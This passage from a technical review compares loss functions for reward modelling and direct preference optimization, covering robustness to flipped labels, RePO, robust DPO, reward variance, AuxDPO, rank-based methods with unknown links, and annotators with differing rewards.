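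| Labels flipped | Sigmoid | Ramp | Unhinged | Hinge | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 92.2% | 77.7% | 89.4% | 89.8% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 89.9% | 76.9% | 81.2% | 80.8% |
| 20% | 85.6% | 86.8% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| 30% | 80.9% | 82.2% | 70.0% | 66.5% | 66.2% |
| 40% | 68.8% | 70.8% | 61.6% | 57.6% | 58.3% |

This is direct evidence for using bounded losses in reward modelling, and the differences are large. The unhinged loss is also symmetric but did much worse than the bounded losses at every noise level, so symmetry alone does not explain their success.

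The experiment probably measures memorization more than misspecification. With unlimited data, a flexible network trained on the logistic loss should still rank most digits correctly at these flip rates. With 10,000 pairs and 100 epochs, it can easily memorize the wrong labels. The bounded losses give less weight to labels that contradict the rest of the data. Bradley-Terry labels are random even before any flips, which may explain why the ramp and sigmoid losses already did better in the first row.

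The second experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. The table gives the share of the trained model's responses that GPT-4o-mini preferred to reference responses. ROPO's loss is a weighted mixture of the logistic and sigmoid losses, and robust DPO corrects the logistic loss for flipped preference labels.

| Loss | HH-RLHF, no flips | 20% | 40% | UltraFeedback, no flips | 20% | 40% |
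|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% |
| Robust DPO | 84.4% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 58.1% | 55.2% |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 85.1% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 62.1% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 84.4% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 63.5% | 60.7% |

All methods used the same data, score and judge, which makes this a cleaner comparison than most. But they also shared β = 0.1, which does not constrain the policy equally under different losses. On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss led DPO by 3.0 points without added flips and by 5.2 points with 40% flips, so more than half of the larger gap existed without added noise. Label errors already in the data or a poor choice of β for DPO could explain that part. The ten random seeds varied only the sampling of responses, so the significance tests do not account for variation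 between training runs. The win rates are also not adjusted for response length.

### Correcting the logistic loss for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed robust DPO in 2024. If each label flips with probability ε, their loss is

[(1 − ε)φ(u) − εφ(−u)]/(1 − 2ε).

Averaging this over the flips gives φ(u), so the expected loss on noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on clean ones. For the logistic loss, φ(−u) = φ(u) + u, and the formula simplifies to

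log(1 + e^(−u)) − εu/(1 − 2ε).

The correction adds a linear term, so the loss stays convex. With unlimited data and the right ε, it solves Long and Servedio's four-pair example, because it recovers the clean logistic loss and a linear model can rank the clean pairs perfectly. It has no effect in the one-feature example, because ε is zero there.

The developer has to know the noise rate ε. If the estimate is too high and the class contains a perfect ranker whose scores can grow without limit, the expected loss has no minimum. If the estimate is too low, some of the noise remains. Conservative DPO (cDPO), an earlier proposal, also needs a rate but adds εu instead of subtracting a multiple of u. The added term discourages extreme scores but does not recover the clean loss.

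In the SymPO experiments, robust DPO used the true flip rate and still did no better than DPO. The linear term in its loss may be the reason. At 40% flips, that term has a slope of −2, while the slope of the logistic term stays between −1 and 0. The total slope is therefore between −3 and −2 however well the model ranks a comparison, so the loss behaves much like the unhinged loss. A model trained with an unbiased correction can still learn poorly from a limited number of comparisons.

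### RePO and the convex envelope

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, start from SimPO and replace its logistic loss with

max(0, γ − M),

where M is the preferred response's average log-probability per token minus the other's. Machine-learning researchers call max(0, x) the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. For positive γ, the RePO loss is a rescaled hinge loss. It is also what SimPO's loss approaches when we divide it by β and let β grow. The two never differ by more than log 2/β, or 0.07 at β = 10.

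Wu and colleagues justify the loss with a theorem about convex envelopes. The convex envelope of a function is the largest convex function that never exceeds it. For score differences u between −a and b, the envelope of the 0-1 loss is max(0, −u)/a. Both functions have their minimum value, zero, at every u from 0 to b. Wu and colleagues conclude that gradient descent on the envelope finds a solution that is optimal for the 0-1 loss.

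The theorem is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. When annotators disagree, minimizing the envelope does not recover the majority preference, even on a single pair. With a 70–30 split, the expected loss is proportional to 0.7 max(0, −z) + 0.3 max(0, z), which is lowest at z = 0, a tie. The loss is uncalibrated because its kink is at zero. RePO avoids this by using a positive γ, but the shifted loss exceeds the 0-1 loss between 0 and γ, so it is no longer the envelope.

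Even with unanimous labels, the argument fails when pairs share parameters. In the one-feature example, the envelope gives an average loss proportional to 0.1w for positive w and 0.045|w| for negative w. The minimum is at w = 0, where every pair is tied. With a positive γ, the minimum moves to w = −γ, where the model misranks 90% of the pairs.

The sum of the pairwise envelopes differs from the envelope of the total error. If w lies between −1 and 1, the total error is 0.9 for negative w and 0.1 for positive w. The convex envelope of that function falls from 0.9 to 0.1 as w rises to zero and then stays flat, so a small step to the right of zero gives w the correct sign. But computing this envelope for a large model is generally as hard as minimizing the total error.

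The experimental results do not depend on this theory. Wu and colleagues trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on responses that a reward model had ranked. Their main measure is the win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length. They also applied the ReLU loss to DPO's score, which allows a two-by-two comparison.

| Score | Loss | Llama-3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
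| Log-ratio to the reference policy | Logistic (DPO) | 48.2% | 70.4% |
| Log-ratio to the reference policy | ReLU | 50.3% | 73.8% |
| Average log-probability | Logistic (SimPO) | 55.6% | 72.4% |
| Average log-probability | ReLU (RePO) | 57.7% | 73.6% |

The ReLU loss was better in all four comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.4 points. For Llama, changing the score made a much larger difference: 7.4 points under either loss. The two comparisons within SimPO's score are cleaner, because the ReLU version of DPO also has a margin that DPO lacks. SLiC also has a hinge loss but reached only 33.9% and 65.1%, so the hinge shape alone does not produce good results.

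RePO's advantage may come from ignoring pairs that the model already ranks well. In one run with γ = 0.4, 58% of pairs had passed the threshold by step 400 of 467 and no longer affected training. Performance first rose and then fell as γ increased. Starting with a large γ and lowering it during training worked better than a fixed value. Ignoring well-ranked pairs is a form of regularization, and it does not protect against badly misranked pairs.

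Tuning is unlikely to have favored RePO, since Wu and colleagues list 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO and only four values of γ for RePO. The simpler search is also a practical benefit. *ξ-DPO* (2026) also aims to simplify tuning. It argues that SimPO's two hyperparameters are hard to choose and uses only one, which it sets from a quantile of the initial reward gaps.

Length can still distort other comparisons. CPO, another variant, sometimes scored higher than RePO on the Arena-Hard benchmark, which does not penalize length, but CPO's responses were about 50% longer.

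### Training a classifier on single responses

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) propose dropping the pairwise loss. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, they argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses in the same order as the true reward (order consistency). They label every winning response 1 and every losing response 0, train an ordinary classifier on single responses, and use its log-odds as the reward. A pair can be misranked only if the classifier mislabels at least one of its responses, so the share of misranked pairs is at most the sum of the classifier's error rates on winners and losers.

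This bound is weak when annotators disagree, and the classifier can learn the wrong order. With unlimited data and capacity, it outputs the log-odds of each response's win rate, which depends on the responses it was compared with. Suppose half of the comparisons are between A and B, with 60% preferring A, and half are between B and C, with 95% preferring B. A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 67.5%, so the classifier ranks B first. A Bradley-Terry model fits both pairs exactly and ranks A first.

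Sun and colleagues also prove a lower bound on order consistency, but it requires very clean labels. If both tolerances in their theorem are 0.05, for example, the bound guarantees an order consistency of only 75%. Even that requires the reward model to agree with 99.75% of the labels and annotators to be right at least 97% of the time on essentially every pair.

The experiments comprised more than 12,000 runs on six language models and two parts of HH-RLHF. Existing reward models supplied the preference labels, with error rates from 5% to 38%. To test each learned reward, the researchers generated 500 responses per prompt, selected the one with the highest learned reward, and scored it with the model that had supplied the labels. The classifiers did better overall and their performance fell less as label errors increased, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels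 were wrong.

The simulated annotators followed a logistic curve, so the Bradley-Terry assumption was true in these experiments. The Bradley-Terry model's weaker performance must have had another cause, such as limited data or the limits of a small network on fixed embeddings. The comparison changes how the model uses pairs, and one of the two classifiers is a set of decision trees instead of a neural network, so it is useful evidence about reward model design but does not test bounded losses against convex ones.

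Comparing responses to different prompts also gave better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality.

### Other shapes for reward models and policies

*Skywork-Reward* (2024) tried several alternatives to the Bradley-Terry loss, including hinge, focal and squared-margin losses. One alternative replaced the logarithm of the predicted probability p with a convex function of p. This bounds the loss from above, because a convex function never falls below its tangent at p = 1. The report still defines its main training objective with the standard Bradley-Terry loss.

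*AdaJudge* (2026) trains its reward model with a focal loss, −(1 − p)^γ log p, which emphasizes hard pairs. With γ = 2, the gradient for a pair at u = −5 is about 3.5 times as large as for a tie, compared with twice as large under the logistic loss. This emphasis helps if the hard pairs are labelled correctly and hurts if they are mislabelled. FocalPO instead reduces the weight of such pairs.

The ramp loss sometimes appears only in a proof. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) shows that the ramp loss is at most a constant times a logistic loss with a margin. Minimizing the logistic loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the ramp loss, but the two losses can have very different minimizers, as in the one-feature example.

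Researchers have also searched for losses automatically. In 2024, Lu and colleagues had a language model propose loss functions, trained a policy with each, and used the results to guide further proposals. Their DiscoPOP loss is

(1 − s) log(1 + e^(−u)) + s e^(−u), where s = σ(u/0.05).

This blend of the logistic and exponential losses is not convex, with a local minimum near u = −0.12 and a small barrier near u = 0.07. Its slope is positive at a tie, where DPO training starts, so the first gradient step favors the rejected response. For badly misranked pairs it grows like the logistic loss, so it offers no protection from outliers. In the one-feature example, its global minimum is at w ≈ −2.7, again with the wrong sign. Non-convexity helps in that example only if the loss also levels off.

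### Is the choice of loss worth the effort?

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 variants on pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems. Every method used the same code and data and was run five times. None of the variants was significantly better than DPO after a correction for multiple tests. Li concludes that changing the loss has a negligible effect.

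The data do not support such a strong conclusion. DPO's accuracy was 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With five runs per method and Li's strict threshold, a variant whose accuracy varied about as much as DPO's would need to lead by about six points for the difference to be significant. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points was not significant. Li also reports a bug that left 12 of the 20 methods with identical training losses in all five runs, so the spread between runs is hard to interpret. In a smaller set of runs after a fix, IPO reached 52.2% and DPO 49.1%. In the study's 7-billion-parameter experiments, DPO led IPO by 83.9% to 81.4%.

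Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO at the smaller size, and it was 11.5 points worse. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO, whereas Wu and colleagues searched values of β from 2 to 8. Li's settings correspond to a target average gap of 5 in log-probability per token, over ten times the 0.3 or 0.4 that Wu and colleagues typically used. These settings may explain the poor result, although SimPO performed best of the offline methods at 7 billion parameters with the same values.

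Other evidence suggests that no variant is best in every setting. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) compared DPO with IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO on two tasks that involved writing product reviews. None of the four was consistently better than DPO, and the researchers kept it.

Tuning can matter far more than the choice of loss. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) varied only the learning rate and β for a 4-billion-parameter model. The best and worst DPO settings differed by about 295 Elo points, which gives the best model's response an 84.5% chance of beating the worst's. DPO's improvement over the starting model was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model worse than it started. By comparison, the sigmoid loss's three-point lead over DPO on unmodified UltraFeedback corresponds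 to roughly 22 Elo points.

The best settings also changed with model size and training data, so borrowing β from another paper is risky. Validation loss was a poor guide. Choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss gave an average of 0.62 on chat benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is the best available setting and 1 the worst. A developer comparing losses should tune the learning rate and β separately for each one, judging settings by the measure that matters for the final model. This need not require full training runs, since Mahadik and colleagues found that the first 20–30% of training helped predict which settings would do best.

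## What ranking accuracy leaves out: from pairwise error to the trained policy

So far, we have judged a surrogate loss by whether minimizing it also minimizes the pairwise error. But developers want a policy that produces good responses, and two reward functions with the same pairwise error can lead to policies of very different quality.

### Equal error, unequal policies

Suppose a prompt has four responses, A, B, C and D, with true rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and each has probability 1/4 under the reference policy. The developer can train a policy by RLHF with β = 1, which ideally multiplies each probability by e^r, where r is the learned reward, and renormalizes. Or the developer can use best-of-N sampling, here drawing 16 responses and keeping the one with the highest learned reward. The table gives the average true reward for each method under four learned rewards.

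| Learned scores for A, B, C, D | Pairs misranked | RLHF | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 (the true reward) | 0 of 6 | 2.49 | 2.99 |
| 3, 2, 0, 1 (C and D swapped) | 1 of 6 | 2.44 | 2.99 |
| 2, 3, 1, 0 (A and B swapped) | 1 of 6 | 2.09 | 2.01 |
| 3, 2.9, 2.8, 0 (top compressed) | 0 of 6 | 2.03 | 2.99 |

Each swap misranks one pair, but under RLHF the swap at the top reduces the policy's expected true reward about seven times as much as the swap at the bottom. This difference appears only once the policy has moved far enough from the reference policy. When β is large, the gain in true reward over the reference policy is roughly the covariance between the learned and true rewards divided by β, and this covariance is the same for both swaps.

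The compressed scores rank every pair correctly but give the worst RLHF policy. Much of the shortfall comes from their scale. When β is lowered to 0.14, the policy moves as far from the reference in KL divergence as it does under the true reward, and the average rises to 2.44. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so compression does not affect it.

Multiplying the compressed scores by ten gives 30, 29, 28 and 0. Every gap is then at least 1, as it is for the true rewards, so both sets of scores minimize a ramp loss of width 1. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, only the true rewards, 3, 2, 1 and 0, minimize the logistic loss, up to an added constant. When the model class is well specified and data is plentiful, switching to the ramp loss therefore discards information that RLHF uses without improving ranking accuracy.

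### Reward variance

RLHF approaches its ideal policy by policy gradient, which samples responses and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that the speed of this process depends on the variance of the learned reward over the policy's own responses, called the reward variance. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least a constant times the reward variance to the power −1/3. If likely responses have nearly equal rewards, the gradient is small, and it cannot grow quickly because the higher derivatives are small too.

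Suppose the policy in the example has stopped writing D and writes the other three equally often. The compressed scores then have a hundredth of the true reward's variance, so the lower bound on training time is 4.6 times as large.

For policies with a separate parameter for each response, Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while training with one that misranks almost every pair can raise it quickly. The inaccurate model scores one good response far above all the others and ranks the rest in reverse order.

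Experiments on Pythia-2.8B tested the theory, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Five reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. A sixth kept the true reward's order but shrank the gaps between its values. All the rewards were normalized to the same scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
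|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, for the average of variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both the policy's own responses and other responses. Training with the perfectly accurate reward model, which had small gaps between rewards, was significantly slower than training with less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training with a learned reward worked better than training with the true reward.

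These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of them designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so they may not be negative for other reward models. The advantage of high variance is also temporary. With longer training on a learned reward, the true reward levels off sooner and may fall, because the policy exploits the reward model's mistakes. In a second experiment, with four public reward models, the best one depended on the starting policy. Training on the model with the highest variance increased that model's reward the most, but the model was too inaccurate for the true reward to increase as much.

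Razin and colleagues trained all five of their reward models with the logistic loss, so their results don't show whether a bounded loss would raise or lower the reward variance.

### Which accuracy predicts the policy?

A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, so accuracy should be most informative there. Consistent with this, the benchmark scores of 113 reward models in *RewardBench 2* (2025) strongly predicted their best-of-N performance. Success in RLHF also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model lineage.

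In RLHF, how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the trained policy's performance can depend heavily on the choice of test pairs. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train policies from the same 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on an existing benchmark, M-RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' performance, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark, CARE, explained over 60%. Both benchmarks measure accuracy, so a low correlation on one does not show that accuracy in general predicts policy performance poorly.

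*R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write a rationale before giving a verdict. On one benchmark, verdict accuracy correlated at 0.37 with the trained policies' performance, compared with 0.95 for a score that also takes the rationale into account. But the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation hard to detect. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores track both best-of-N and RLHF results better than other benchmarks do. All four papers evaluated their own benchmark or score, so independent comparisons would be more convincing.

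### Policies that misrank their training pairs

DPO has no separate reward model, but we can check whether the trained policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that the open models of the time ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets. On one validation set, two 7-billion-parameter DPO models, Zephyr and Tulu 2, each ranked 42% of pairs correctly. When the log-probabilities were divided by response length, Zephyr ranked 54% correctly and Tulu 2 ranked 53%. With a typical β and perfect optimization on the true preference shares, DPO would have reached 97% to 99%.

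The reference policy accounts for much of this gap. Suppose it makes the rejected response e^c times as likely as the preferred one. DPO scores each response by how much its log-probability has changed from the reference, so the policy ranks the pair correctly only if the score difference is at least βc, which means a loss of at most log(1 + e^(−βc)). With β = 0.1 and c = 20, a plausible value for long responses, the loss on that pair has to fall from 0.69 to 0.13. Even perfect training achieves this only if more than 88% of annotators choose the preferred response. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF, fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs were ranked correctly when the validation loss reached its minimum.

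DPO's pairwise error depends on the change from the reference policy, not on the final probabilities, so these figures are not evidence against the logistic loss as a surrogate. Higher ranking accuracy is also not always better. It rose with the win rate early in DPO training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept improving. Chen and colleagues took this as support for using stronger reference models and training on fresh responses from the current policy. SimPO, from the same year, avoids the dependence on the reference policy by removing that policy from the score.

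### Where DPO's projection lands

Gopalan and colleagues ask instead what DPO does with perfect training and unlimited Bradley-Terry data. The space of possible rewards has one dimension for every combination of prompt and response, but a policy with d parameters can express only a d-dimensional surface within it. DPO projects the true reward onto this surface, weighting each pair by its frequency. When β is large, the policy stays near the reference and the surface is almost flat.

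In the earlier three-response example, the surface is the line of rewards (θ, 0, −θ) for a, b and c, and the true reward (1, 0, 2) lies off it. If annotators compare only a with b, DPO matches their log-odds at θ = 1. If they compare only a with c, it does so at θ = −0.5, and if they compare only b with c, at θ = −2. A mixture of pairs can produce any value between −2 and 1. For a large β, the average true reward changes by about −θ/(3β), so whether DPO improves the policy or makes it worse depends only on which pairs are compared.

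RLHF with an accurate reward model doesn't depend on the pair frequencies. Near the reference policy, it amounts to projecting the true reward onto the same line by least squares, with each response weighted by its reference probability. Here that gives θ = −0.5. The residual, (1.5, 0, 1.5), has no effect on the policy because the contributions of a and c to θ cancel.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds room for this leftover part to DPO's scores. Each response gets an auxiliary variable δ(y), subject to

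Σ π_ref(y) δ(y) ∇log π_ref(y) = 0,

where the sum is over responses (and prompts, weighted by their frequency), and the gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters. In the example, the condition means that a and c have the same δ. The scores can then match all three log-odds exactly, but only with θ = −0.5. As long as annotators compare at least two of the three pairs, their frequencies no longer matter.

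On real data, AuxDPO replaces the constraint with a penalty and uses 2n auxiliary variables for n comparisons, far fewer than the model has parameters. The 2n gradients are then likely to be linearly independent. If they are, only δ = 0 satisfies the constraint exactly, so enforcing it would reduce AuxDPO to DPO. AuxDPO's practical gains may therefore come from the penalty allowing violations of the constraint rather than from the mechanism in the theory.

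Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO with DPO on three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the models on RewardBench 2 and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, after training them either on part of the same benchmark or on UltraFeedback. AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 combinations. The largest model answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before training, 27.1% after training on UltraFeedback with DPO, and 39.3% after training on it with AuxDPO.

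### Ranking the comparisons when the link is unknown

AuxDPO still assumes a logistic link between rewards and preferences. Kallus drops that assumption but requires the policy class to contain the target policy, which has the highest average reward within a fixed divergence budget. With KL divergence, as in DPO, the difference t between the target policy's log-ratios for two responses is their true reward difference divided by some β. The preference probability is therefore an unknown increasing function of t alone, which econometricians call a single-index model. The developer doesn't need to know β in advance, because they can rescale the scores after training to meet the budget.

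Even when the link is unknown, the data can determine the relative sizes of the score gaps, because the gaps are additive. Suppose a second set of scores changes each gap t to m(t), where m is an increasing function. The gap from A to C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C, so m(u + v) must equal m(u) + m(v). If there are at least three responses and the gaps are varied enough, only multiplication by a constant satisfies this.

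One of Kallus's methods, RSPO, exploits this by maximizing an AUC over pairs of comparisons. Each pair has one comparison that the second response won and one that it lost, and is ranked correctly if t, measured in favor of the second response, is higher in the comparison it won. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the sign of t in each comparison. In the four-response example, 88% of Bradley-Terry annotators prefer A to C and 73% prefer C to D. The compressed scores get both signs right but make the gap between C and D 14 times as large as the gap between A and C, so they have a lower AUC than the true reward.

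Fitting only the signs also converges more slowly. For linear scores, the error falls as n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−1/2) for the AUC method. But sign fitting allows the link to differ from pair to pair, as long as two responses with equal rewards are each preferred half the time.

Maximizing the AUC directly would give a good guarantee. Near the optimum, the AUC shortfall is at least a constant times the squared error in t after the best rescaling, and the policy error is at most a constant times the unsquared error. A shortfall of s therefore allows a policy error of order √s. But the AUC is flat almost everywhere, so in practice Kallus minimizes the logistic loss

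log(1 + e^(−(u_i + u_j)))

over pairs of comparisons i and j, where u is the log-ratio difference in favor of the response that won. With an excess logistic risk of ε, the AUC shortfall can be of order √ε, a square root like the one in the logistic loss's ψ-transform. The policy error can then be of order ε^(1/4), so halving this bound requires cutting the excess risk to a sixteenth. Kallus describes the bound as a conservative worst case that low-noise conditions can improve.

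A non-logistic link also makes the surrogate misspecified, even when the class contains the target policy. As in Gao and Zhou's analysis of AUC, this logistic loss is lowest when the score is the log-odds of the preference. If the link isn't logistic, the log-odds are a nonlinear function of t and generally aren't additive, so no policy can produce them and ε cannot reach zero.

The experiments fit this account. Kallus simulated 1,000 comparisons with ten possible responses and a link that averages two logistic curves, shifted by s in opposite directions. At s = 1.5, a reward gap of 0.5 splits annotators 51 to 49, and a gap of 2.5 splits them 99 to 1. All methods did well at s = 0. DPO and the logistic version of RSPO got worse as s grew, although RSPO was somewhat more robust at small shifts. PSPO, which fits the best increasing link for each candidate policy, performed roughly the same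 at every shift. OSPO, which estimates the link by regression, did best at every shift.

A test on Qwen3-0.6B, with simulated preferences on 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts, gave similar results. RSPO was the most stable of the three methods, but Kallus treats the results as qualitative because each method had only four runs. The theory doesn't cover a policy class that lacks the target policy. In that case, each method would find its own best approximation, which could be far from the target.

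### Annotators with different rewards

Kallus assumes that all annotators share one reward and differ only by random noise. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, instead divide users into equally common types, each with its own reward and Bradley-Terry model. Their target is the policy that maximizes average reward across types minus the usual KL penalty. They consider much richer data, in which every type labels every pair, because anonymous comparisons cannot identify this policy.

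They call a loss consistent if its minimizer approaches the target policy as the data grow. Informally, they call a loss sample-inefficient if it has to discard every pair on which the types disagree. They prove that with more than three types, every consistent direct loss is sample-inefficient. The theorem covers losses that average over pairs and depend on the prompt and responses only through the policy and the reference policy.

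DPO is consistent if it is trained only on unanimous pairs, those where every type prefers the same response, and its score is multiplied by the number of types. If Δ_u is type u's reward difference between y and y′, the probability that every type prefers y is the product of the σ(Δ_u), and the probability that every type prefers y′ is the product of the σ(−Δ_u). The ratio of the first to the second is e^(ΣΔ_u), so among unanimous pairs the log-odds that y is preferred equal the number of types times the average reward difference.

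The other pairs cannot help. If we hold the average reward difference fixed and vary the individual differences, the ratio of the probabilities of the two unanimous outcomes stays the same, but the relative probability of each pattern of disagreement changes in its own way. The minimizer must stay the same as these probabilities change, so the loss cannot respond to any of the patterns of disagreement.

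Suppose type 1 prefers y by 6, while types 2 and 3 each prefer y′ by 2. The majority favors y′, but the average reward favors y. All three agree only 1.6% of the time, and 88% of those unanimous labels correctly favor y. But if each annotator clicks the wrong button 3% of the time, only 45% of the unanimous labels favor y, and the method picks the wrong response. More types also leave less data. With ten types that each prefer y 70% of the time, only 2.8% of pairs are unanimous.

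Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimous loss on HH-RLHF with three simulated types that preferred long, short and medium-length text. Training on unanimous rather than anonymous labels raised the reward model's agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% of test pairs, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. But they redrew the three labels for each pair until all of them matched, so no pair was lost and the experiment did not measure the effect of discarding data.

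As a more practical alternative, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type, relabeling the comparisons with the average of these rewards, and then running DPO. This method uses every label and is consistent if each type's reward can be learned, but the developer has to know each annotator's type and has to train and store several models.
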